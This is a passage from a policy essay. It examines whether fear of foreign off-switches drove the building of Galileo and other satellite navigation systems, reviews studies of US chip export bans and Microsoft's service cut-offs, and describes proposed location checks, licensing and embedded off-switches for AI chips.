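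Ministers took a long time to persuade. They put off a firm commitment in December 2000, and the April 2001 approval did not release most of the money. In November 2001 the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that the public would have to pay €2.5 billion, and in December ministers failed to agree again. Britain, the Netherlands and Germany doubted that the project would pay for itself. Ministers released €450 million on 26 March 2002, according to European Sources Online's *Transport Council gives the go ahead to Galileo, March 2002* (2002). The European Space Agency's matching offer of €550 million would have expired at the end of that month.

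Loyola de Palacio, the commissioner in charge, welcomed the vote by promising that Galileo would bring 150,000 skilled jobs and €10 billion a year, then added that it would help Europe keep its autonomy. One critic called Galileo "the common agricultural policy in space". By then, selective availability had been off for almost two years.

### The encrypted service

Fear of a cut-off shows most clearly in Galileo's Public Regulated Service, an encrypted signal for governments. In a January 2002 note, reprinted as Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002), the Commission explained that police, civil protection and defence users would still have this signal in a crisis, when they might have lost access to other services. It warned that without Galileo, Europe would lose its autonomy in defence within 20 to 30 years. In another paper, quoted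 by Beidleman, the Commission warned that without its own satellite navigation, Europe would be "impotent" in any security mission that Washington did not support.

European officials wrote down their fear of the American off-switch shortly before ministers released the money. This is the strongest documentary evidence for the claim in any of the navigation programmes.

Even in Galileo's case, motives overlapped. In the same note, the Commission complained that an American company would not sell the processors that decode encrypted signals, only complete receivers at 10 to 50 times the price. Britain saw no need for the encrypted service. France threatened to withdraw its support if Galileo did not have one, but according to Beidleman it also planned to build Galileo into weapons for export. The French firm Thales was already describing the market for such equipment in 2002.

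The United States objected to the frequencies Europe wanted to use for this signal. An international radio conference in 2000 had allowed Galileo to use part of the band in which the Americans planned a new military signal, the M-code. Europe intended to place its encrypted signal directly over the M-code, which would have prevented American forces from jamming one without the other.

In December 2001, just before the transport ministers met, deputy defense secretary Paul Wolfowitz wrote to NATO defence ministers urging them to keep Galileo out of the M-code's frequencies (SpaceDaily, *US Warns EU Above Galileos Possible Military Conflicts*). A British minister later confirmed the letter in parliament and said that no European government had raised military concerns about Galileo with Britain's defence secretary (Hansard, 2002). The Commission replied that encryption would keep enemies out,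 and suggested that Washington's real aim was to protect its monopoly on secure navigation.

American officials denied this. They told allies that they saw "no compelling need" for Galileo, but the U.S. State Department's *Media Note Explains U.S. Position on GPS-Galileo* (2002) offered cooperation if Europe went ahead. The note acknowledged that the military had plans to deny GPS to adversaries in specific conflict areas, but said the military had never used them.

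Beidleman thought the overlap could have forced Washington to consult Europe before jamming anyone. If so, Europe had found a cheaper way to weaken an off-switch than building a complete substitute. A few satellites on the right frequency would be enough to ensure that using the switch also harmed its owner.

Europe also wanted an off-switch. In 1999 the Commission wrote that it must be possible to deny Galileo to enemy forces in a war. European Sources Online reports that in March 2002 officials were considering how to withdraw the signals in a crisis, with a security board of member states making the decision. A country outside the EU that relied on Galileo would therefore have been subject to EU control instead of US control.

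### The settlement of 2004

The EU and the United States signed an agreement on 26 June 2004 that covers both denial and trade. The text appeared as the European Union's *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (2011).

- Galileo and GPS must not interfere with each other, except locally in areas of military operations.
- Both sides intend to prevent hostile use of satellite navigation while keeping service going outside areas of hostilities.
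- Neither side may restrict its open civilian signal, except for reasons of national security.
- A side that wants to change its signals must notify the other, which has three months to raise concerns and start consultations.
- Both sides will use a common design for their civilian signals, so that one receiver can easily use both.

Europe moved its encrypted signal away from the M-code. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-EU Summit* (2004) announced that Galileo would not harm American and NATO forces' ability to wage navigation warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's receivers. Europe thus gave up its means of obstructing American jamming but kept its satellites, its encrypted service and its access to the equipment market.

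Europe did fear American denial, but the fear in the Commission's papers was mostly of losing the signal at home or on a mission without the Americans, and Europe's own satellites still helped with both. Europe gave way on the point that would matter most to a state that expected to fight the United States. China did expect that, and would have had no reason to accept such terms.

### Eight years late

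Europe met only one Galileo deadline, which was set by an international radio rule. Europe had applied for the system's frequencies on 13 February 2001 and had five years to launch a satellite that used them or lose its claim. The first experimental satellite went up in December 2005, weeks before the deadline.

The other deadlines slipped. The Commission had planned for full service in 2008, with private investors paying €1.5 billion of the deployment cost. Governments ended talks with the investors in June 2007 (European Commission, *Progressing Galileo*, 2007). Galileo opened its first services in December 2016, almost 18 years after the Commission proposed it. The estimated cost rose from €2.2–2.9 billion in 1999 to €3.25 billion in 2000. By 2002 it was €3.6 billion, according to Satellite Today (2002). By the time the first services opened, press reports commonly put the total at about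 €10 billion.

Having its own system did not guarantee Europe a signal either. In July 2019 a fault in Galileo's own ground equipment interrupted its service for about a week. Most users did not notice, because their receivers kept using GPS.

### Fear of a cut-off against the other motives

Europeans had some reason to distrust American suppliers. In the early 1970s the United States would not launch Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite, until it had assurances that the satellite would not compete commercially with Intelsat, the international satellite organisation that Washington dominated. The Europeans gave in, and then built their own rocket, Ariane. Beidleman presents this as the model for Galileo. The refusal did lead to a successful substitute, but the United States was refusing a new service, so the case is closer to a sales ban than to an off-switch.

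A large enough potential loss can also justify insurance against an unlikely event. The European Space Agency, in ESA's *Why Europe needs Galileo*, cites a Commission estimate that 6–7 per cent of Europe's GDP, about €800 billion a year, depends on satellite navigation. Suppose that losing the signal for a year would destroy a tenth of that, or €80 billion, and that a €10 billion system gives 20 years of protection. Building pays once the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeds

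$$\frac{10}{80\times 20}\approx 0.6\%$$

or about one in 160. Lewis thought the real chance was nil. However, Europe's own system also protects it against accidents in GPS, which do happen, and officials did not need to separate the two risks to want a backup.

The Commission proposed Galileo six weeks before NATO began bombing in the Kosovo war in March 1999, so the war can explain some of the support for the programme but not its origin. European forces depended heavily on American ones in Kosovo, which strengthened the military argument for Galileo, and several governments concluded afterwards that Europe's defence needed its own navigation signal.

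The other motives could probably have produced Galileo without the fear of a cut-off. The Commission wanted control over transport systems, the space industry wanted a large project, and the governments that needed the most persuading argued about profits. Fear of a cut-off alone would have been much less likely to produce Galileo. It motivated France, but Britain, Germany and the Netherlands controlled much of the money, and nothing suggests that it would have persuaded them.

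### The other programmes

The Soviet Union developed GLONASS, now Russia's system and the oldest rival of GPS, for its own missiles, ships and aircraft, just as the United States developed GPS for its own military. It was not trying to escape dependence on another country, though critics of off-switches often include GLONASS among their examples. Development began in 1976 and the first satellite was launched in October 1982, before the United States promised GPS to civilians in 1983.

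The revival of GLONASS is a better candidate, since Russia could by then have used GPS instead. Russia completed the set of 24 satellites in the mid-1990s but failed to replace them as they wore out. By December 2000 only 11 of the 73 satellites launched since 1982 were available, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology. Russia therefore let its system decay while the United States was deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal. It started a recovery programme in 2001, after the degradation had ended and as oil revenues were recovering, and had a full set again in 2011.

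Japan took the most cooperative route, building satellites that broadcast signals GPS receivers can use. Its Quasi-Zenith Satellite System (QZSS), begun in 2002, uses orbits that keep satellites high over Japan for much of the day, where buildings and mountains do not block them. As in Europe, the private partners pulled out and the government took over. A four-satellite service opened in 2018. Tokyo has since decided to expand to at least seven satellites, which would let receivers in Japan find a position without GPS, but it lost one of the new satellites in a launch failure in December 2025. Japan seems to worry much more that an enemy might disable GPS than that Washington might withhold it.

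South Korea approved the Korean Positioning System (KPS) in 2021, with service planned for 2035. The government argued that banks, power grids and telephone networks must keep running if foreign navigation services fail in an emergency. North Korea has repeatedly jammed GPS in the South, though KPS alone would not prevent this. The United States declared its support for KPS in May 2021, which suggests it did not fear losing leverage over South Korea.

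Britain's programme is the only one on the list that followed an undisputed refusal of access, and the only one that a government has abandoned. After Britain voted to leave the EU, Brussels excluded it from the secure parts of Galileo's encrypted service, which British firms had helped to build. In 2018 London set aside £92 million to design its own system. Estimates of the full cost ran from £3 billion to £5 billion, and in September 2020 the government dropped the plan and began looking for cheaper options. British forces still had the American military signal.

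| Programme | Relation to Washington | Start | American switch named in decision papers? | Years to service | Cost | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLONASS | Adversary | 1976 | No sign of it | About 19; complete again in 2011 | $4.7 billion for the revival alone | Global service |
| BeiDou | Rival | 1994 | Not in the official histories | 18 regional, 26 global | About $8 billion estimated for the global stage | Global service |
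| Galileo | Allies | 1999 | Yes, among several reasons | Almost 18 | €3.25 billion planned; about €10 billion by 2016 | Global service |
| NavIC | Partner, not an ally | 2006 | No; Indian control stressed | About 12 | $375–380 million | Regional service with the minimum of four satellites |
| QZSS | Ally | 2002 | No; built to supplement GPS | 16 | About $1.7 billion in 2013 contracts | Supplements GPS; expansion under way |
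| KPS | Ally | 2021 | Partly; failure of foreign services | 14 planned | 3.7 trillion won, about $3.3 billion | In development |
| British system | Ally | 2018 | No; exclusion by the EU | None | £3–5 billion estimated | Dropped in 2020 |

The costs cover different things, so they give only a rough idea of scale. The Japanese contracts, for example, include 15 years of operation. The dates are more comparable, and every programme took about 12 years or more from approval to service.

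### States that took up a rival's system

Almost no other state that used GPS built its own satellite navigation system. Canada, Australia and Turkey were among the countries that discussed joining Galileo in the late 1990s, and none has built a constellation. Neither has Taiwan, although it would need satellite navigation badly in a war.

States on bad terms with Washington are a harder test. Iran has been under American sanctions for decades and has launched satellites on its own rockets, so it has a motive and some of the skills to build its own system. It signed an agreement with China on using BeiDou in 2015. After the war with Israel in June 2025, when jamming disrupted GPS across the country, an Iranian deputy minister named BeiDou as an alternative. Pakistan also turned to China and uses BeiDou's military signal. China did something similar in 2000, when Russia agreed to let it use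 GLONASS, including to guide munitions.

These states now depend on a different supplier. China decides who may use BeiDou's military signal, just as the United States decides who may use the M-code. Pakistan evidently considers Beijing less likely than Washington to cut it off, a judgement that has more to do with politics than with satellite design.

China encourages such choices. It intends to build BeiDou into infrastructure around the world, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *To Be More Precise*, a US Air Force study. The Jamestown Foundation's *BeiDou and Strategic Advancements in PRC Space Navigation* suggests that BeiDou could insulate China's partners in a conflict with the United States, and notes that the US-China agreement to make GPS and BeiDou work together has made it easier to switch away from GPS.

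### Receivers as cheap insurance

Most users never have to switch, because their receivers use several systems at once. Each system keeps its own time, so a receiver that mixes two of them has to find one more number than usual. If the receiver's clock runs ahead of GPS time by *b*, and GPS time runs ahead of Galileo time by δ, then for a Galileo satellite at position **s**ᵢ

$$|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{s}_i|=c\,(t_{2,i}-t_{1,i}-b-\delta)$$

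For a GPS satellite, δ drops out. With three unknowns for the position **x**, one for *b* and one for δ, the receiver needs five satellites in all. If the operators broadcast δ, as the 2004 agreement commits both sides to do, four satellites are enough, in any mixture. Because the civilian signals share a frequency and a similar design, a receiver can use the same antenna and radio for both and mainly needs extra processing.

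Such a receiver costs its owner almost nothing and removes most of the value of a home-built system as insurance. In the earlier example, a 2 per cent yearly chance of a cut-off that costs $30 billion made 20 years of protection worth $12 billion. Suppose a user now has two suppliers, each with a 2 per cent chance of cutting it off in a given year, independently of the other. The chance of losing both is

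$$0.02\times0.02=0.0004$$

or one in 2,500, and protection is worth $240 million. The suppliers may not act independently, of course. If one of them joined the other's cut-off one time in ten, the chance of losing both would be 0.2 per cent and protection would be worth $1.2 billion. That is still far below the $10 billion cost of the system in the example.

The first countries to build rivals to GPS therefore gave other countries less reason to build their own. By 2011 GLONASS was complete again, and civilians in any country could buy a receiver that did not depend on the United States alone. States that approved programmes after that, such as South Korea, must have had other reasons or valued complete control very highly.

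This insurance does not remove the risk of jamming in a shared band, which India also faces, and it is little help to an army that needs an encrypted signal and has permission to use only one. It is cheap because governments broadcast their civilian navigation signals free to the whole world, but nobody gives away the output of AI chips on those terms.

### The leverage Washington kept

The United States can no longer degrade civilian navigation across a whole country by changing the GPS signal alone, because a modern phone would still navigate using Galileo, GLONASS or BeiDou.

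Europe's concession in 2004 preserved Washington's ability to jam Galileo on the battlefield. Washington also controls access to the M-code, which gives it leverage over allies whose weapons depend on that signal. NATO made GPS its primary navigational aid, and equipment designed around the American signal still depends on GPS even with Galileo available.

Europe built Galileo to reduce its dependence on the United States, but its need for American launches gave the United States some leverage again. Europe's new rocket, Ariane 6, was late, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had cost Europe the use of Soyuz rockets. In 2024 the EU had to make an agreement with the United States on launching Galileo satellites, which the Council of the EU published. SpaceX launched four that year to keep the system up to strength.

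### The four tests across the cases

The dates rule out the switch as the original cause of GLONASS and BeiDou. Galileo, NavIC and QZSS began after the United States had turned selective availability on, and KPS began long after the United States had turned it off for good. There is clear written evidence only for Galileo and KPS that officials worried about losing the foreign signal before they committed most of the money, and the South Korean officials were worried about failure from any cause.

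The timing of the spending gives the claim little support. No state sped up its programme in response to a confirmed American denial, and none cancelled its programme when selective availability ended. GLONASS did the opposite of what the claim predicts. Galileo, BeiDou and NavIC spent most of their money after 2000, though regional denial may explain some of China's spending.

The comparison between states is the strongest evidence against the claim. If foreign-controlled off-switches drove states to build their own systems, the states with most to fear should have built first. Counting Europe as one, ten powers have put satellites into orbit on their own rockets. Seven of them, including the United States, have built navigation satellites or are building them. The other three, Israel, Iran and North Korea, all have small economies, and Iran and North Korea are among Washington's bitterest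 enemies. Outside this group, only Britain, which gave up its own rocket in 1971, has seriously started a programme, and it stopped.

The ability to build therefore predicts building better than the fear of a cut-off does. A defender of the claim can answer that distrust of foreign suppliers may lead states to build both rockets, such as Ariane, and navigation satellites. That would make general distrust of suppliers a cause of Galileo, but it would not show that any particular switch was a cause, or that leaving the switch out would have kept the customer.

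## What statistical studies of chip export bans show

Economists' studies of American sales bans on Chinese firms test whether a buyer that loses foreign technology replaces it, either by finding other suppliers or inventing its own. This is one step in the argument that off-switches drive states to build their own hardware.

Most of the studies use the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations whose activities it considers contrary to American security or foreign policy. American firms need a licence to sell to these organisations, and the default is usually to refuse one. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) reports at most 25 Chinese additions to the list in any year before 2018 and an average of 140 a year since.

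The studies compare blacklisted firms with similar firms that stayed off the list. This method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect of blacklisting on an outcome *Y*, such as patents, as

$$(Y^{\text{listed}}_{\text{after}}-Y^{\text{listed}}_{\text{before}})-(Y^{\text{others}}_{\text{after}}-Y^{\text{others}}_{\text{before}})$$

If a blacklisted firm goes from 10 Chinese suppliers to 14 while a similar firm that was not blacklisted goes from 10 to 12, the estimated effect of the ban is 2 additional suppliers. The estimate is right only if both firms would have added the same number of suppliers without the ban. That assumption is hard to meet because Washington picks firms that are advancing in sensitive fields.

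### Finding other suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, matches the Entity List and two smaller American lists with a commercial database of who supplies whom. It identifies 92 blacklisted Chinese firms with known American suppliers and follows each for up to three years before and after its listing.

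Blacklisted firms formed 49 to 60 per cent more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than comparison firms did. Their total number of suppliers hardly changed, but the Chinese share rose by about a third and the American share fell by about a quarter. They also seem to have bought more from American allies. The revenues of their suppliers in Europe, Japan, South Korea and other allied countries rose by 14 to 17 per cent. For example, Chinese firms bought more chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML until the Netherlands restricted those sales too.

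The study's main weakness is that it counts supplier relationships without measuring what firms buy through them. A firm that loses an American chip designer and signs up a Chinese cable maker therefore appears to have replaced its supplier. The Chinese half of the study also rests on only 211 yearly observations of blacklisted firms, and it compares them with importers in any industry. Electronics firms may have been turning to local suppliers faster than other firms anyway, although the blacklisted firms and the importers showed no clear difference in trend before the listings.

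American suppliers pulled back further than the law required. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably for fear that those customers would resell the goods. They also formed about 40 per cent fewer new Chinese relationships. (The paper gives 60 to 68 per cent, but its coefficients yield 38 to 41 per cent, and a dropped minus sign would explain the gap.) So unlisted Chinese firms also have a reason to look for local suppliers. The bans also lowered the share prices of affected American suppliers by 2.5 per cent relative to the market, a total loss of $130 billion.

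*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, uses monthly trade figures for the products that Washington restricted. American chip exports fell after the restrictions, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose. The trade figures don't identify the buyers. American equipment makers also have factories in Singapore, so some of the rise may be American companies shipping from there instead of from the US.

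### Inventing more, or not

The strongest evidence that bans stimulate invention comes from an older policy. In 2006 the Commerce Department proposed restricting exports to China of 77 categories of goods with both civilian and military uses. After a review it dropped 18, and the rule took effect in 2007 for the other 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. This is a better comparison than most because the second group had nearly faced the same ban.

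Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by almost 90 per cent, and imports from the whole world fell by 55 per cent, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. Affected firms raised research spending by 49 per cent and filed 41 per cent more patents. The increase extended beyond the goods they had lost and came mostly from private firms. Sales nevertheless fell by about 3 per cent.

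Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed 361 per cent more patents in the restricted technologies. The percentage is large because the starting point was low: the rise was about 0.07 patents per firm per year, which implies a starting point of about 0.02. Across the 1,321 affected suppliers, that is some 90 extra patents a year. The study identified these suppliers from 2014 tax records, seven years after the rule, so it may partly have selected firms that had succeeded in replacing American goods. When the comparison is limited to closely matched firms, the increase in patents remains statistically significant, but the increase in research spending does not.

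The Entity List, by contrast, seems to have reduced patenting by the firms on it. *Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, found 182 blacklisted firms in a global patent database and matched those added between 2013 and 2019 with firms in the same sector that had similar patent records. Blacklisting cut patent applications by 9.9 per cent. The fall was 14 per cent when the paper gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited more often.

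Only firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States filed fewer patents. The rest did no worse, and on some measures did better. Firms with the largest stocks of good patents lost less. Patents are an imperfect guide because a blacklisted firm has less reason to file abroad, where it is losing customers, and perhaps some reason to keep its work secret. The patent data end before the chip rules of October 2022.

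Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, studied manufacturing and information technology firms on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022. Blacklisting had no significant effect on firms' research spending. Government subsidies to blacklisted firms rose by about 23 per cent, and their assets fell by about 6 per cent, though the fall in assets did not hold under a second method.

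Hayakawa and Yang think this explains why other studies find that blacklisted firms do more research. Those studies often measure research spending as a share of assets, and the share rises when assets shrink. The explanation is probably incomplete. A 6 per cent fall in assets raises the ratio by

$$\frac{1}{0.94}-1\approx 6.4\%$$

whereas *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, which also uses stock-market firms, puts the rise in research intensity at 16.58 per cent in the year after listing. It attributes the rise partly to subsidies. If both studies are right about the subsidies, the Chinese government was paying firms to keep up research that the ban would otherwise have reduced, or to add to it.

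Stock exchange data also leave out Huawei, the telecommunications company that Washington has targeted most heavily. Hayakawa and Yang report that its research spending rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018, the year before the United States put it on the Entity List, to 161.5 billion in 2022. That is growth of about 12 per cent a year, down from about 19 per cent a year in the three years before 2018, so the increase does not prove that the ban backfired, though people often cite such figures as proof.

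### Switching without catching up

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies looked at different firms. Results are mixed for firms that lose an American component, which have to redesign their products, find new suppliers and often manage without their American partners. Chinese firms that make rival components gain customers, and the evidence on them is consistently positive. Crosignani and colleagues found more business for Chinese suppliers, Liu and colleagues found more patents among them, and Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply the blacklisted fields. If a ban eventually weakens American leverage, it will probably be through these suppliers.

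Blacklisted firms can find new suppliers and still shrink. Crosignani and colleagues found that such firms gained new Chinese suppliers. Albertson and colleagues, at the American research organisation MITRE, studied similar firms, both private and listed, using company accounts from 2012 to 2024. They found that blacklisting cut revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and assets by 36 per cent on average.

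Albertson and colleagues conclude that the list shrinks Chinese firms but does not drive them out of business. The evidence for shrinkage is stronger than the evidence for survival. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list had enough data to be studied. Each needed at least three years of accounts after its listing, so a firm that collapsed within two years could not appear. The requirement also excludes nearly all of the 491 firms that Washington added in 2023 and 2024. The shrinkage may be overstated too, because a blacklisted firm can move its business to a new company under another name, and its revenue would then seem to collapse even though the work continued.

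None of these studies measures whether Chinese chips got better. A patent records a new idea, and a firm can file many on packaging or circuit layout and still be unable to make the chip it used to buy. AI computing depends on how many chips a country can make, how fast they are and how well software runs on them. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra invention led to lasting technological upgrading.

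### What a sales ban can tell us about a switch

All of these studies measure what happened after a supplier refused to sell. A ban gives local suppliers new customers, who seem to drive much of those suppliers' invention. An unused off-switch creates no new customers by itself, so it should stimulate home production less than a ban does.

One group of blacklisted firms in the study by Hayakawa and Yang faced something close to an unused threat. They could still get American goods because officials reviewed each licence application on its merits, but they had good reason to fear a complete refusal later. They built up their inventories and did not increase their research. Stockpiling would not protect firms against an off-switch, and the study does not show whether they would instead invent, find a second supplier or accept the risk.

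A more basic limit is that the method compares some Chinese firms with others, so it cannot detect anything that affected all of them. If Beijing responded to American controls by funding the whole chip industry, blacklisted and other firms would both do more research, and the estimated effect would be zero. Hayakawa and Yang mention this as a possible reason for their result. The claim about off-switches is mainly about what governments do, which is what these studies are least able to measure.

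### Two cut-offs in software

Two disputes in 2025 involving services already in use show how customers behave when a foreign supplier can end a service remotely, though neither concerned chips.

On 18 July the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft owns nearly 49 per cent. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara, and staff lost Outlook email and Teams messaging. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data and to products for which it held "fully paid-up licences", according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). It turned to Rediff, an Indian internet company, for temporary communications, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

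Nayara also sued, and the Delhi High Court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Microsoft had restored all services by 30 July, just before the next hearing, and Nayara withdrew its petition (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). Microsoft said it was discussing continued service with the EU (Lokmat Times). Nayara said its business had not suffered. It did cut output at its refinery, but *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2025) attributes the cut to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

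An American company applied European sanctions to an Indian customer, Nayara, and a lawsuit in India may have helped to reverse the decision within days. Nayara needed a replacement only briefly and used an existing local supplier. A country that lost its AI chips could not replace them that quickly.

The facts of the second case are in dispute. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email account. Critics immediately called for European alternatives, according to *Criminal Court*, a report from the German technology news site heise online. Khan moved to Proton, a Swiss email service.

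Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had not ended or suspended its services to the court. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* adds that Microsoft had been in contact with the court while Khan's account was being disconnected. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* reports another version of the company's defence, that the court itself moved Khan's email to Proton. Smith's statement can be true even if Khan lost the account, because Microsoft's customer was the court and the court's service continued.

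That autumn, about half a year after the first report, the court was preparing to leave Microsoft altogether. *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*, in Scottish Legal News, reports that the court chose openDesk, a German package of office software, and that Washington was thought to be considering sanctions on the whole institution. The court feared a cut-off that had not happened, and its decision followed an incident that Microsoft denied. This is one of the clearest cases so far in which fear of a switch made a user leave. But the court did not have to build anything, because openDesk is open source. Anyone may copy the program and run it on their own computers, so no supplier can later take it away.

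## What the proposals for AI chips would let a foreign government do

The International Criminal Court could plan to leave Microsoft because anyone may copy the replacement software it chose. AI chips are harder to copy, so a state that distrusts its supplier has to ask what the supplier has built into them. The current proposals would give the supplier's government up to three powers: to see where a chip is and what it runs, to refuse permission for a use, and to stop the chip.

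*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close engineers are to building them. The four grades are currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering work but no new research), requiring research and development (plausible but without a working prototype), and speculative. Several of the mechanisms that only monitor are ready or nearly so, while those that would disable hardware still need research.

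### Seeing where a chip is and what it runs

The leading proposal for checking a chip's location relies on timing.

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker built in, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip replied.
4. The server measures how long the exchange took.

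Nothing travels faster than light, so if the round trip took a time *t*, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

$$d\le\frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. If the server is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, the chip cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. A congested network makes a chip look farther away than it is, so an honest owner can fail the test by accident. A chip in the wrong country cannot pass it as long as the key stays inside the chip.

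The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light in an optical fibre covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond. At that accuracy, the method can distinguish Malaysia from China but not Singapore from a data centre just across the strait in Johor. The method would still work where GPS would not, because GPS signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

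Estimates of the cost of location verification differ. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Using existing cloud servers might cost less. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and recommends timing checks backed by physical inspections. It predicts that the checks will produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention.

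Attestation is a signed report from a chip about itself. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100, an AI chip for data centres. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the low-level software that runs it, carries a valid signature. It then signs a report that another processor can verify. Cloud companies already use this to reassure customers who share machines. A government could use it to confirm that a developer had run a particular safety test, or had kept a training run below some limit, without seeing the model.

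That use is further off than the location check. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the feature did not yet cover work spread over several chips, and the largest training runs use thousands. It also does not protect the chip from its owner, because its designers meant it to protect cloud customers from one another. The H100 also counts the calculations it performs, and a later design could limit that count. Ansari considers the counters weak for setting a limit, because the owner can access them through the firmware.

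A government that learns where chips are can refuse to sell more to whoever moved them, so a location check can be used to enforce a sales ban even though it does not stop the chips from running.

### Refusing permission

A cloud provider can already cut off a company that rents computing power by closing its account, a method Ansari classes as widely used. This does not affect chips that a customer owns and runs in its own building, but an operating licence would make it possible to cut those off too.

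1. The chip asks for a licence and proves its identity.
2. The issuer decides whether this owner may go on using it.
3. If so, the issuer signs a licence for a fixed period.
4. The chip checks the signature and works at full speed until the licence expires.
5. Without a new licence, the chip slows down or stops.

In one version, from the research institute RAND, a chip with an expired licence drops to 1 per cent of its performance, so a 30-day training run would take more than eight years. RAND compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks extra processor features for a fee. The comparison shows that the engineering is realistic, but it is weaker evidence that customers would accept the arrangement, because Intel's buyers pay for something extra and do not risk losing what they have.

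The issuer could make a licence depend on the chip's location. Ansari describes a scheme called region locking, in which a chip stops working if it cannot prove where it is.

Some proposals would build a permanent limit into the chip before it is sold. For example, a chip could have a fast connection only to a fixed group of other chips, which would make it hard to assemble a cluster big enough for the largest training runs. Ansari rates this as speculative and notes that new training methods need much less communication between chips. The limit would also give the supplier no leverage after the sale, because it would stay the same whatever the buyer did.

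### Stopping the chip

A government cannot reliably switch off a chip by sending it a signal because, as Petrie points out, the chip's owner can shield it or take it off the internet. Petrie's embedded off-switch therefore stops the chip unless it keeps receiving permission. Thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip. Each controls a piece of logic that the chip needs and keeps its own count of the work it may still allow.

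1. When the chip is switched on, the count is zero and the block allows nothing.
2. The block produces a random number, which the owner passes to whoever issues licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its count.
5. Every operation reduces the count by one, and at zero the block stops its piece of logic.

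The random number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. It has 128 binary digits. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each received two licences a day for five years, the chance that a new number would match any of the earlier ones is

$$\frac{10^{4}\times10^{6}\times2\times1{,}825}{2^{128}}\approx10^{-25}$$

Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use fewer than 400 million, or under 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 is tight once each block includes protection against attack. Even blocks ten times as large would use about 5 per cent of the chip's transistors, which is substantial but probably not prohibitive.

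All of these designs are open to physical attack, but the embedded design would be harder to attack because an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the chip. Ansari expects that a well-equipped state could defeat the protection on individual chips but would find it too expensive to do so on thousands. He worries more about someone tampering with a whole production run at the factory.

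The count resets to zero at every restart, so an owner cannot save up permission, and a stored chip is useless without the issuer. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time to repair a broken connection, with satellite links or couriers as a last resort for delivering them. A cut-off would therefore take days to take effect, which is slower than changing a satellite signal but much faster than waiting for chips to wear out.

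An embedded switch could also fail by accident. If the issuer lost every copy of its signing keys, the chips would stop for good, and if someone stole the keys, the switch would protect nothing. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and using separate keys for different batches. The switch would still add a new way for a buyer's computing to fail, so a cautious buyer would have a reason to want an alternative even if it trusted the supplier's government.

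Nobody can add these blocks to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for leading firms to develop such hardware, and four more years for enough of it to reach users. By that estimate, if work began in January 2027, the switch would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie has also proposed a firmware version that would use chips' existing security features. It would be the fastest to deploy but easier to defeat.

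### Who would hold the keys

Whoever signs the licences has the power, and Petrie leaves open who that should be, mentioning domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement. Shared control would divide the signing among several parties. If *n* governments hold keys and a licence needs *k* signatures, the number that must refuse in order to stop a chip is

$$n-k+1$$

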